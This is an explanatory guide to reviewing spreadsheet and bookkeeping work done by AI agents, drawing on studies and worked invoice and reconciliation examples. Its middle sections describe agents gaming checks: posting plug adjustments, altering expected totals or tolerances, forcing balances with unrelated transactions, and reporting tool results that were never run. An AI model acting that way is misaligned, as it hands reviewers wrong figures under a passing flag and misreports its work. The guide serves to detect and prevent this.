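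*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed 22 people using an automatic tool to check articles based on data. Thirteen let the tool begin but made the final decision themselves. People with less experience of data were more willing to leave the decision to the tool. Participants often trusted the tool's written conclusions while disregarding broken or wrongly scaled charts it produced with them. A reviewer might similarly trust "ALL CHECKS PASS" on a summary page despite error values elsewhere in the workbook.

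One participant stopped using the tool for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong. Overall, its verdicts were right in 44 of 45 cases, compared with 42 of 45 for the participants themselves. A single false alarm could similarly lead a reviewer to ignore later flags.

In the PISTA study by Sabouri and colleagues, 16 participants each worked on spreadsheets with both PISTA, which pauses at every step, and an ordinary agent that made all its changes and then summarised them. Participants identified an average of 2.12 issues per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the ordinary agent, although PISTA itself pointed out some of these. They completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent, so following the steps made little difference to the final result.

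PISTA increased participants' trust, with mixed effects on how carefully they checked. One participant felt less need to be thorough as a result, while another kept checking by hand and still trusted PISTA more. The study didn't test pass marks, and most participants were graduate students who often used language models, so it provides little evidence of how a busy manager would react to one.

Adding a general warning to the flag probably won't help much. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, one study found that a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how people used its diagnostic advice. Describing where an AI system tends to fail was more effective and improved how people verified errors in three subject areas. For the six invoices, a line beside the flag could therefore read "4 of 4 checks pass. No check tests whether each invoice is in the right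 department."

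## When an agent makes the figures agree

A flag can show OK because its formula is faulty or because the agent changed something to get that result. If a user tells an agent that every check must pass, the agent can respond to a difference by correcting the error that caused it, or by removing the difference and leaving the error in place.

In the bank reconciliation, where the statement was 550 above the books, the agent could post an "adjustment" of 550 to the books. Both balances would then be 13,150 and the check would pass. But the correct balance is 12,550, so the books would be 600 too high and would still omit the bank fee.

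This plug causes more work a month later. By then the two cheques and the deposit have reached the bank. If nothing else happens, the statement shows 12,550 and the books still show 13,150. The two differ again, now by 600, and no item from the new month explains it, so somebody has to search the previous month's entries to find the adjustment.

### Five ways to pass the same check

An agent that can edit the whole workbook can change any part of a check: the workbook's figure, the expected figure or the tolerance.

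Suppose the agent has entered invoice 1045 as 1,290 instead of 1,920, so the control total is 9,370 instead of 10,000. Each of the following changes makes the check pass.

| What the agent does | Workbook total | Expected total | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects invoice 1045 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Nothing is wrong any more |
| Adds a row of 630 called "adjustment" | 10,000 | 10,000 | The row count is 7 |
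| Raises invoice 1041 from 1,200 to 1,830 | 10,000 | 10,000 | The weighted total is 2,520 too low |
| Types 9,370 as the expected total | 9,370 | 9,370 | The supplier's statement shows 10,000 |
| Raises the tolerance to 700 | 9,370 | 10,000 | The tolerance column shows 700 |

The change to invoice 1041 makes a second invoice wrong, and it is the hardest change to notice. The row count and hash total are right, and so is the total for Sales, because both invoices belong to that department.

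The agent can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. It may assume that the 630 is a delivery charge, or treat the failed check itself as the problem to fix. Either way, the reader gets a wrong workbook with a green flag.

### Forced matches in AccountingBench

In July 2025 the research company Penrose Labs published AccountingBench, a test in which language models had to close a real software company's books each month for a year. Penrose compared their results with a human accountant's. According to the developers, quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Their errors then compounded until balances were more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars. Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood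 the source data, then struggled to correct them.

Penrose also reported that models used unrelated transactions to make bank balances match. This is worse than adding a row called "adjustment", because a real transaction has a supporting document and looks normal in a list. It can also create a second error. If the agent takes a payment of 550 from the credit card account to fill a gap in the bank balance, the card account will be off by 550.

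Models have improved a great deal since then, but later tests still find books that don't balance and books that balance but are wrong. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports on 24 agents that each built valuation workbooks for 48 companies. The balance sheet didn't balance in 4% of the workbooks from Claude Opus 4.8, 8% from Claude Fable 5, 40% from GPT-5.6 Sol and 60% from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

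Readers can see when a sheet doesn't balance, but forecasts typed in as numbers instead of calculated could hide the imbalance. Lu and colleagues therefore test for these too. One agent's program had written the value 5,000 into eight columns of the same row of assets. Such cells don't change when other figures do, so the workbook describes only one scenario.

Their test for typed forecasts limits a workbook's score when fewer than 90% of the forecast cells contain formulas. In the workbook with the 5,000s, 233 of 269 cells (87%) did. The test would miss a single typed plug among 269 cells, because more than 99% of them would still contain formulas. Listing every typed number in the forecast years would be a better way to find a plug.

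An agent may also stop looking for errors when the books agree without being forced. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting entries. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria.

In one practice task, the model Muse Spark 1.1 had to review how a law firm recorded costs paid on behalf of clients. The detailed list of these costs and the matching general ledger account both had a balance of 0.00. Several other comparisons also passed, and the model concluded that the ledger needed no dollar correction. But the firm had booked 23,500 dollars of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as costs advanced to the client. Benchek and colleagues explain that the model took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing, when it should have investigated whether costs were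 in the wrong account.

### When feedback rewards agreement

*FinBalance* (June 2026) measured what happens when a model learns that its figures don't agree. Each of its 710 bundles contains invoices, contracts, bank statements and other documents from an invented business, along with some irrelevant ones. The model has to write the bookkeeping entries, cite the documents behind each entry and report the closing balance sheet.

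In 230 of the bundles, the documents contradict each other in one of 23 ways, with ten bundles for each. In one example, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an expired exemption certificate. The right answer for these bundles is to name the contradiction and leave the entries and balance sheet empty.

The other 480 bundles are sound. For these, the researchers scored each balance sheet the model reported and used an ordinary program to calculate the one that the model's entries implied.

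| Model | Reported balance sheet right | Balance sheet implied by the entries right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

For four of the models, the balance sheet implied by their entries was right 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the one they reported. These models often wrote suitable entries and then added them up wrongly. In a workbook, formulas that build the balance sheet from the entries would avoid this problem.

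Consistency alone did not indicate quality. GPT-5 had almost no gap, but its balance sheet was right less than half the time by either measure. Grok-4.3 had a small gap partly because it submitted only 40% as many entries as it should have, so both versions were incomplete.

The researchers then let three models with a large gap revise their answers, using a smaller set of 120 sound and 23 contradictory bundles. A program showed each model where its reported balance sheet differed from its entries, such as current assets reported as 48,500 when its entries came to 51,300. The message didn't include any correct figures.

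This raised the accuracy of the reported balance sheet by 30 to 33 points on the sound bundles, but it made all three models worse at naming the contradiction in the contradictory ones.

| Model | Change in contradictions named correctly | Equivalent number of bundles, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −13 points (not statistically significant) | 3 fewer |
| Qwen 3 235B | −17 points | 4 fewer |
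| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −52 points | 12 fewer |

The researchers' explanation is that a model that initially overlooked the contradiction was told only about the mismatch in its balance sheet, which pushed it to reconcile the figures when it should have questioned the documents.

The explanation seems incomplete, because a contradiction the model missed in its first answer would have counted as a miss without the feedback too. For the score to fall, the models must also have failed to name contradictions they would have named without the feedback. The feedback clearly reduced detection for two of the models, though with 23 bundles the size of the reduction is uncertain.

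A second round of feedback made the trade-off worse for Gemini 3 Flash. Its gain in accuracy rose only from 32.5 to 35.8 points, while its loss in naming contradictions grew from 13 points (three bundles) to 21.7 points (five bundles).

An agent that repairs its own totals could therefore do harm if nobody has first checked whether the sources agree. It seems safer to have the agent list contradictions in the documents before it sees any failed check, and to keep that list unchanged while it corrects the workbook. *FinBalance* didn't test this order.

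Some contradictions are much easier to find than others. Before any feedback, the six models correctly named the problem in 98% of attempts when a bank statement's closing balance conflicted with its transactions, but in only 23% when a business reclaimed tax that its documents didn't support. A program can check the bank statement by adding up its lines, so the agent's judgment is needed more for the tax claim, where it was weakest.

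The test also shows a weakness in requiring a document for every entry, a common defence against plugs. On the smaller set of bundles, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. A stronger instruction to cite carefully reduced this by only 1.4 points. Removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points, so the main difficulty was choosing among similar documents.

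A document number beside an entry is therefore weak evidence until somebody opens the document. A program can confirm that the document exists and contains the amount. This check would catch an "adjustment" with no supporting document, but not an unrelated transaction for the same amount.

All the bundles contain clean text from invented businesses, and stronger models than these six now exist. Newer models may add up their entries correctly the first time, and may be more likely to preserve a contradiction when a check fails rather than make the figures agree.

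### Reports of steps that never ran

An agent can also report that two totals agree without having compared them. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 33,583 runs by 13 agents that had simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. The agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Gurram treats these rates as lower limits.

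The software around the models was much of the cause. When an agent wrote a tool request and its final answer in a single piece of text, the software accepted the answer and ended the run without sending the request. A better design would stop the model after it writes the request, run the tool, and then let the model continue.

The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, and they all ran in the same software, so the rates probably don't apply to current products. But the test also shows how hard such reports are for readers to recognise. Three people judged 100 of the answers as right or wrong from short task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of the tools' data. They agreed in 91 cases.

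Gurram then recomputed the correct results for the 85 answers where this was possible. The majority human verdict differed from the recomputed one in 18 cases. On closer examination, the data supported the recomputed verdict in 16 of these and clearly supported neither in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

The grading method made an even larger difference for one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. A program that compared the wording of its answers with a reference text graded 63.4% of 306 runs as right. When a program checked the tools the model had run and the values it reported, only 5.6% were right.

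In a workbook, a live formula addresses this problem better than a sentence saying that the totals agree. If the check has to run outside the workbook, its result should come from the log that the surrounding software keeps, because an agent could make up a convincing log itself.

Checking an agent's answers for suspicious signs may add little. Gurram tested a monitor that used fixed rules to withhold suspicious answers and took about 7 millionths of a second per run. It let fewer wrong answers through, but mainly because it withheld many answers. It did no better than withholding the same number at random.

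### A line for unexplained differences

The easiest remedy is to change the request. If the user writes "All checks must pass", the agent has no correct response when a source is wrong or a document is missing. The user could instead ask the agent to correct only the errors it can trace to a document, and to list every other difference with its amount, what the agent has examined and what evidence would settle it.

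*OfficeTown* applies this rule to customer deposits, supplier credits and the unresolved $42.50 in card payments. The agent must also leave the original files unchanged so that a reviewer can compare its work with them.

For the misread invoice, the line might read: "Unexplained: 630. All six invoices are present. The amount on the scan of invoice 1045 is hard to read." A reviewer can settle this by looking at one scan. If the agent had spread the 630 over other invoices, the reviewer would have to check all six.

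The line returns some work to the reviewer, and an agent may use it to avoid work it could have done. In the bank example, an agent could list the whole 550 as unexplained without matching any cheques. The request should therefore require the matched and unmatched items as well as the remaining difference. The reviewer can then see some of the agent's work and what it left undone.

The overall flag should show FAIL while any difference is open. If the agent can clear the flag by moving a difference to the unexplained line, that line becomes another kind of plug. A human reviewer can still decide to accept the workbook after seeing the amount.

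As a longer-term remedy, Benchek and colleagues suggest training models to report contradictions in the documents and refuse to post entries that the evidence doesn't support. Until models do this reliably, the person making the request has to state that a reported difference is an acceptable result.

### Keeping the expected totals back

An agent can't adjust a workbook to reach a total it doesn't know. Suppose the requester withholds the supplier's statement total of 10,000 from the agent. When the agent delivers 9,370, the requester sees a difference of 630 while the error is still in one place.

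It is especially useful for the requester to hold an independent total because, as *MBABench-2.0* (2026) found, agents seldom bring in outside figures on their own. The requester can then check the deliverable against at least one figure that the agent could not have adjusted to fit.

Somebody has to obtain the total, though, and the agent can't use it to find its own mistakes. A careful agent that knew the total was 10,000 might have noticed the shortfall, reread the invoices and corrected number 1045 without help. Withholding the total means another round of work, and once the requester reports a shortfall of 630, the agent can work out the expected total anyway.

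A compromise is to share some figures and keep others. The requester could give the agent the control total and keep the weighted total of 10,440,800. An agent that corrects invoice 1045 will match both. If it raises invoice 1041 by 630 instead, it will match the control total but miss the weighted total by

$$630 \times (1045 - 1041) = 2{,}520.$$

The figure that the requester keeps should respond differently to a correction and a plug, which the total for Sales would not do here.

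The requester could also reply only "pass" or "fail", without the size of the difference. This makes it harder for the agent to construct a plug, but also harder to find the error. An agent that knows the difference is 475 can go straight to invoice 1044. The better choice depends on whether the requester has another independent figure in reserve.

### Locking the checks

In Excel, the requester can protect the sheet and lock the cells that hold the expected figures, tolerances and result formulas, so that nobody edits them by accident. But this does little to restrain an agent that creates or edits the file with a program, because the program can remove the protection or write a new sheet.

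A safer method is to keep the check sheet in a separate file that the agent can read but not change. When the agent delivers the workbook, the requester copies its data into that file or compares its formulas with the originals. The comparison should include the typed tolerances and expected figures, because an agent could leave every formula intact and still change the tolerance from 0 to 700.

This method needs a stable layout. If the agent adds a column for a good reason, a locked formula may sum the wrong one and cause a false alarm. For a monthly report that always has the same columns, the requester needs to prepare the sheet only once. For a one-off analysis, writing the checks in advance may take longer than reviewing the finished work.

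Locked checks would stop an agent from typing 9,370 as the expected total, but the agent could still change the data by adding a row of 630. The locked sheet therefore needs several checks, such as a control total, a row count and a weighted total, because it would be hard for a plug to satisfy them all.

### Recomputation by someone else

A second person or agent can recompute the results from the original files. This takes more work than the other remedies, but it can expose a plug that satisfies every check in the workbook. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that does something similar for work by AI agents.

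Sauron receives the original request, the agent's reply, the finished files and the log of the agent's steps, along with a list of criteria. For each criterion, it works as follows:

1. A language model searches the files and the log for evidence, and states each finding together with its exact location.
2. A separate step retrieves the evidence from that location. A program compares exact values, and another language model judges findings that need interpretation, seeing only the finding and the cited passage.
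3. The system accepts a verdict only if confirmed findings support it, and records those findings for a reviewer.

In one case, a user asked an agent to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replied that it had updated the report. The saved report showed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A check inside the report could have passed, because the correct figure appeared only in the log.

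Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of runs. Each pair had a sound version and a version with a planted fault, such as a made-up claim or a change that was never saved. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the sound versions. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 deliverables had faults like these, it would flag 97 of them along with 18 sound ones.

The checks cost $0.21 and took 30 seconds per version. In a separate test on 100 longer runs, with about 26 criteria each, checking cost about $3 per run. This is much less than an hour of an accountant's time costs, but much more than a formula does.

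In a smaller test, hiding the log from Sauron lowered its F1 score (which combines missed faults and false alarms, with 1 the best possible) from 0.96 to 0.81. But having the log wasn't enough, since two other systems that received it in full caught only 74% and 84% of the planted faults, with more false alarms. When an agent's claims conflicted with the saved files, both systems flagged sound versions more often than faulty ones.

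Checking each finding against its source accounted for 40% of Sauron's cost in that smaller test, but removing this step lowered the F1 score by only 0.03. A user with many low-value deliverables might reasonably leave it out. All the runs came from a single model working as a personal assistant, and the faults in the paired test were artificial, so the results for real financial workbooks could be worse.

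*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related system in which one part does the work and another checks it. In one task, the agent had to prepare a budget workbook with consistent expense totals and revenue after tax. The checking part at first looked only at labels and headings, so it could have accepted a workbook with the right headings and wrong totals. An updated version read the expense and revenue cells, which made it possible to recompute the totals.

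The part of the system that inspects the work can revise its own checks between attempts, but the task's requirements stay fixed. A new version replaces the old one only if a separate reviewer compares both versions' reports on the same work and prefers the new version's report, regardless of which it sees first. This makes it harder for the system to improve its results by loosening its checks.

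The full system succeeded on 37.0% of 600 office tasks. The rate fell to 34.3% when the inspector could only read the record of the agent's actions, without opening files or running new checks. On 133 professional tasks from GDPval, the average quality score was 82.4% with active inspection and 80.5% without it. These gains are modest, and the system made six attempts at each task and did further work to inspect, compare and revise them.

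Lin and colleagues used the same language model for both parts and warn that the two may misread evidence in the same way. In one finance task, the inspecting part mistook a file's timestamp for the date of the business event and chose a wrong result.

Recomputation doesn't catch errors that both parties share. Suppose 10% of an agent's workbooks are wrong and the second party independently misses 3% of the errors. Then 0.3% of all workbooks are wrong and get through. But if half of the wrong workbooks result from a misunderstanding that both parties share, at least 5% of all workbooks will be wrong and get through, however carefully the second party does the arithmetic.

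Using a different model may reduce this overlap, and so may giving the second party the original request and files before it sees the first agent's workbook. A second party that starts from the workbook may adopt the first agent's reading of an unclear invoice. A person can reread the amounts on six invoices in a minute. For 6,000, the second party could recompute every total and reread a random sample of the scans, chosen after the first agent delivers its work.

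## What to inspect after every check has passed

A workbook can pass every check without a plug or a loosened tolerance and still be wrong. The reviewer should decide what to inspect next based on which errors the checks could have caught.

The table below assumes well-built checks, meaning that the expected counts, grand totals and hashes come from the source file, the comparison with an outside record goes item by item, and the rough estimate is of the grand total. "Sometimes" means that whether the check catches the error depends on the error's size or location, and "Missed" means that the error nearly always passes.

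| Error | Counts and totals | Hash of copied data | Internal balance | Outside record | Units and limits | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or repeated rows | Caught | Caught | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Sometimes |
| Mistyped value | Caught | Caught | Sometimes | Caught | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Swapped values | Missed | Caught | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong category | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Missed |
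| Wrong unit | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong period or file | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Misread request | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Wrong method | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Unsupported source | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sometimes | Missed | Missed |
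| Offsetting errors | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Missed |

Each kind of error can get through for a simple reason:

- A few lost rows may be too small to show up in an estimate, and a ledger still balances if both sides of an entry are missing.
- A mistyped value passes any balance that doesn't use it, and any limit or estimate that it still fits.
- Swapped values leave plain sums unchanged.
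- An item in the wrong category keeps its amount, which is why a trial balance can't reveal rent booked as repairs.
- Figures under the wrong unit label can match the source digit for digit.
- Data for the wrong period agree with their own totals, because the expected totals come from the same file.
- After a misread request, the workbook may be a correct answer to a different question.
- With a wrong method, correct inputs go through formulas that agree with each other.
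- An entry that cites the wrong document adds up like any other, so *FinBalance* scores entries both with and without their document references.
- Offsetting errors cancel in the total.

Checks are therefore good at catching copying errors and poor at catching wrong choices, such as which account, file or formula to use.

### How often work that passes is wrong

Beancount is a plain-text bookkeeping language. Its compiler, the program that reads the entries, rejects any transaction that doesn't add up to zero or names an unknown account. In *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages*, Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues (2025) asked five small open models to invent business events that would change a company's liquidity and to write an entry for each. They examined 300 of the results, and an accounting expert judged the content.

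| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | 120 | 40.0% |
| Amounts don't balance | 70 | 23.3% |
| Unknown account | 53 | 17.7% |
| Compiles but is wrong | 32 | 10.7% |
| Compiles and is correct | 25 | 8.3% |

Of the 57 entries that compiled, 32 (56%) were wrong. One recorded a company selling its own long-term debt for 700 euros. It added 700 to cash and 700 to debt, so it balanced, but a company can't sell what it owes. Asking another model to review such cases didn't help at the time. Figueroa and colleagues showed GPT-4o ten nonsensical events, and it missed the problem in all of them.

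All of these models are now old, so the rates don't apply to current agents. The compiler was still useful, because 44% of the entries that compiled were correct, compared with only 14% of all 180 entries the models wrote. But a pass is good evidence only if the agent often makes the errors that the check catches. If an agent hardly ever writes an unbalanced entry, the reviewer learns almost nothing from seeing that an entry balances.

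Newer models are close to that point. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) gave 12 models the evidence for 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organisations and asked for the entry each organisation had posted. In the models' best of three attempts, the amounts agreed 97.8% of the time on average, but the most important account was right only 56.3% of the time.

The models had to choose from a median of 569 accounts per task. The right account could depend on which wallet a payment came from or which trading strategy it belonged to. Khattab and colleagues compared the answers with what the organisations had posted, so some of the accounts marked wrong may be defensible. Either way, most of these entries would have passed a control total.

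*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) found a similar gap in programs that retrieve data. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote three programs for each of 30 questions, using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. When the model had only the question, the name of the dataset and the output format, 71 of the 90 programs ran successfully, but 46 of those gave a wrong answer. In 39 cases, the program had selected the wrong data.

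A card describing the dataset's codes and units reduced these wrong selections from 39 to 4. With the card and up to three attempts, all 90 programs ran, but 21 answers were still wrong. Nine had the wrong structure, six the wrong unit, four wrong values and two the wrong selection. Showing the model its error messages didn't improve accuracy. It got 69 of 90 answers right with them, and also 69 when Necula sent the same request again without them.

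### Which wrong workbooks a check could have caught

Poeltl and colleagues tested agents that build financial models and looked for the causes of the errors in every workbook with wrong final answers. They didn't test which checks would have caught each error, so the last column below is a judgment based on their examples.

| Cause | Share | Example | Could a check in the workbook catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
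| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month | Sometimes |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it | Rarely |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank | Nearly always |
| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 | Usually |
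| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% | Yes |

The last three causes account for 28% of the wrong workbooks, and simple checks could have caught most of them. For example, counting the filled answer cells would have revealed a blank sheet. In another workbook, the agent recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, which a check on signs would have caught. The customer share above 100% made one market look about 50 times too large, and an upper limit on that share would have prevented the error.

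Misread instructions are harder to classify. An independent payroll estimate would catch the doubled payments. But if the agent writes the check itself, it may repeat the mistake of multiplying monthly salaries by 24 instead of 12, and then the check will pass.

Other misreadings are too small for a rough estimate to catch. In one case, agents used simple interest although the task asked for the Canadian compound method. Canadian mortgages usually compound interest twice a year, so a 6% loan has a monthly rate of

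$$1.03^{1/6} - 1 = 0.494\%.$$

Dividing 6% by 12 gives 0.5%, so the first month's interest on a loan of 300,000 is 1,500 instead of about 1,482. That is 1.2% higher, and both versions produce a repayment schedule that ends at zero.

Seven agents made a different mistake on a question about the cash-flow movement in share capital. They reported the balance, 933.6 million, instead of the movement, 26.4 million. A balance check can't catch this because both figures can be correct in the same workbook. Precise labels might help if they state the date of each balance and the period of each movement.

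Totals can balance even when the work contains errors of judgment. Some agents repaid debt only from cash while a committed credit line remained unused. Their debt schedules still added up, and only someone who knew the usual practice would have objected. Once a firm has seen or anticipated such an error, it can write a check for it, for example, one that fails if a payment is overdue while credit is available.

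The mix of causes varies with the strength of the agent. Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of the wrong workbooks, and errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13%. For the eight agents with other models, the shares were 52% and 47%. According to Poeltl and colleagues, the stronger agents make far fewer errors in building and delivery, but not fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

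Of 100 wrong workbooks from a stronger agent, 85 would be due to misreading or judgment. Even if checks caught a fifth of those and all of the other 15, 68 wrong workbooks would still pass. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, even the most accurate agent got all the answers right only 59% of the time.

### Why strong models fail at accounting tasks

The accounting test by Benchek and colleagues gives more detail on what goes wrong. They had a language model sort 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models in July 2026 into categories developed with accountants.

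| Failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion from text or other non-numeric information | 22 |
| Wrong way of filtering, joining or combining data | 16 |
| Dropping or contradicting a correct earlier result | 7 |
| Misapplying an if/then rule | 5 |
| Failing to link information from several sources | 3 |
| Not finding the right information | 10 |
| Not following the instructions | 8 |
| Poor planning or self-correction | 3 |

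None of the 74 runs fell into the categories for wrong calculations or misuse of tools, so a check that only repeats the arithmetic would have found little.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released 15,000 dollars of restricted money. The amount and the arithmetic were right, so someone had to open the document to see that the donor hadn't written it. On a task about a new tenant, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole business, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

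Checks could catch some of these failures. If a model calculates a correct figure but uses a different one in its final answer, a formula that compares the two will show the mismatch. Row counts before and after a join can also catch some of the 16 data-handling errors, but they won't catch a filter that removes the wrong customers.

The runs came from hard tasks on which the models had scored poorly, so the proportions may differ in routine bookkeeping. Models have also improved. The top score on the test's current results page, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is 71.5%, compared with 56.4% in July. The test now has 100 tasks instead of 160, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The best models still fully complete only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

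### An order for the review

These results suggest spending the first minutes on what the agent set out to do, before looking at individual figures:

1. Reread the request and compare it with the scope stated in the deliverable.
2. Confirm the period and the source.
3. Trace the largest items.
4. Check a random sample of rows.

The order matters because mistakes in scope or source can make the later steps pointless. If the agent used May's invoices instead of June's, every row will match the file it came from.

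For the first step, it helps to reread the request before looking at the results, because a finished table can make the interpretation behind it look obvious. Yan and colleagues list the choices an agent makes when it turns a question into a calculation: the source, scope, meaning of the data fields and statistical definition. The agent can state these in one or two lines at the top. For the canteen job, it might write "Costs before tax, both canteens, January and February, from the supplier's price file". A reviewer who wanted tax included will quickly see the problem.

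Sometimes the request is incomplete. Necula first ran the Eurostat test with instructions that omitted two requirements, including the required form for the unit. The scoring program then rejected answers that met every stated requirement, which lowered one result by 23.4 percentage points. If the deliverable follows a reasonable reading of a vague request, the reviewer should correct the request too, or the same problem will return next month.

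Rerunning the same agent is a poor substitute for rereading. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents that misunderstood a task wrote nearly the same wrong fix on each run. Using another model helps more, since on 16 tasks only one of the four models tested was misled. But on seven others, at least three were.

The reviewer can confirm the period by comparing the earliest and latest dates in the data with the request. For a forecast, the reviewer can also check the date to which the results apply. One task in the test by Poeltl and colleagues asked for a company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's standard function for this calculation gave the value on 31 December 2026. At a discount rate of 8%, a value of 100 million would grow to about 104.3 million over the 201 days between those dates, and neither figure would look odd on its own.

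Confirming the source means checking that the agent used the current version of the right file and opened the documents that govern the work. In the law-firm task where the agent missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees, it had read the bills and the ledger but never opened the addendum that set out which costs the firm could recover. A list of opened files, taken from the log of the software running the agent, would have shown this. In spreadsheet work, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6's most common failures were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong target.

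### Tracing the largest items

Tracing means following a figure from the result back to its source document. For each item, the reviewer checks that the document exists, supports the amount and belongs to the right period, and that the item is in the right category.

A few items often make up most of the total. In the six invoices, the three largest are 3,245, 2,310 and 1,920, which add up to 7,475, about 75% of the total. In a list of thousands of invoices, checking the 20 largest may take half an hour and cover a good part of the money.

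The reviewer should trace figures in both directions between the workbook and the source documents. Tracing the largest figures in the workbook to their documents reveals amounts that are too high or have no document. It won't reveal an invoice for 90,000 that the agent entered as 900, because that row is now far down the list. Tracing the largest invoices in the source folder to the workbook will reveal that error, as well as any large invoice missing from the workbook.

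It is also worth recalculating one item by hand, using the request instead of the workbook's formulas. If the agent used the wrong interest method for every loan, recalculating one loan will reveal the error as well as recalculating 60 would. Where the rules differ between groups, such as domestic and foreign suppliers, the reviewer needs to recalculate one item from each group.

### Sampling the remaining rows

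Random sampling is useful for errors that affect some rows but not others, such as misread scans or wrong categories. If a share $p$ of all rows is wrong, the chance that $n$ random rows are all correct is about

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of the rows are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 60 contains no errors is $0.95^{60}$, or 4.6%, and it is lower if more rows are wrong. Finding no errors in the sample therefore puts the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence.

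To find the limit for other sample sizes, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Random rows, all correct | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Wrong rows this allows in 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About 570 |
| 60 | 4.9% | About 290 |
| 100 | 3.0% | About 180 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 60 |

A clean sample of 60 may be enough for a list of sales leads, where a few wrong rows do little harm. It is too small for a payroll of 6,000 payments, which could still contain almost 300 wrong ones.

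To draw the sample in Excel after delivery, the reviewer can fill an empty column in a copy of the file with `=RAND()`, sort by that column and take the first 60 rows. The first 60 rows of the original file are not a suitable sample because they may all come from one supplier or one week.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong row in the sample. If the reviewer overlooks one in five wrong rows, a clean sample of 60 only puts the error rate below about 6.1%. Reading down the workbook for anything odd will miss believable mistakes, so it helps to check each row against its source document.

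Sampling is least effective at finding rare, large errors. Suppose one invoice among 6,000 has an extra zero and overstates costs by 500,000. A random sample of 60 invoices has a 1% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to sample 5,700 for a 95% chance. A control total would catch this error, and tracing the largest items probably would too.

If no independent total exists, the reviewer can draw, say, 60 random dollars from the total and check the invoices they belong to, which gives larger invoices a greater chance of selection. An invoice that makes up 5% of the total then has about a 95% chance of being selected. An invoice entered far too low still has little chance, so this doesn't replace tracing from the source.

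A random sample can also miss errors that occur together. If the agent misread an entire file that supplied 1% of the rows, a random sample of 60 has about a 55% chance of including none of that file's rows. Taking at least a few rows from every file fixes this. Rows that the agent left out can't appear in a sample from the workbook, so part of the sample should come from the source documents. If 30 rows come from the workbook and 30 from the source documents, the limit for each set is 9.5% instead of 4.9%.

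If one row in the sample of 60 is wrong, the error rate could be as high as about 7.7% at the same level of confidence. Correcting that row and then drawing new samples until one has no errors would make the result meaningless. The reviewer should find out why the row is wrong and check every other row that the same cause could have affected, such as all the rows taken from blurred scans if the agent misread one, or all the rows a rule applies to if the agent misunderstood it.
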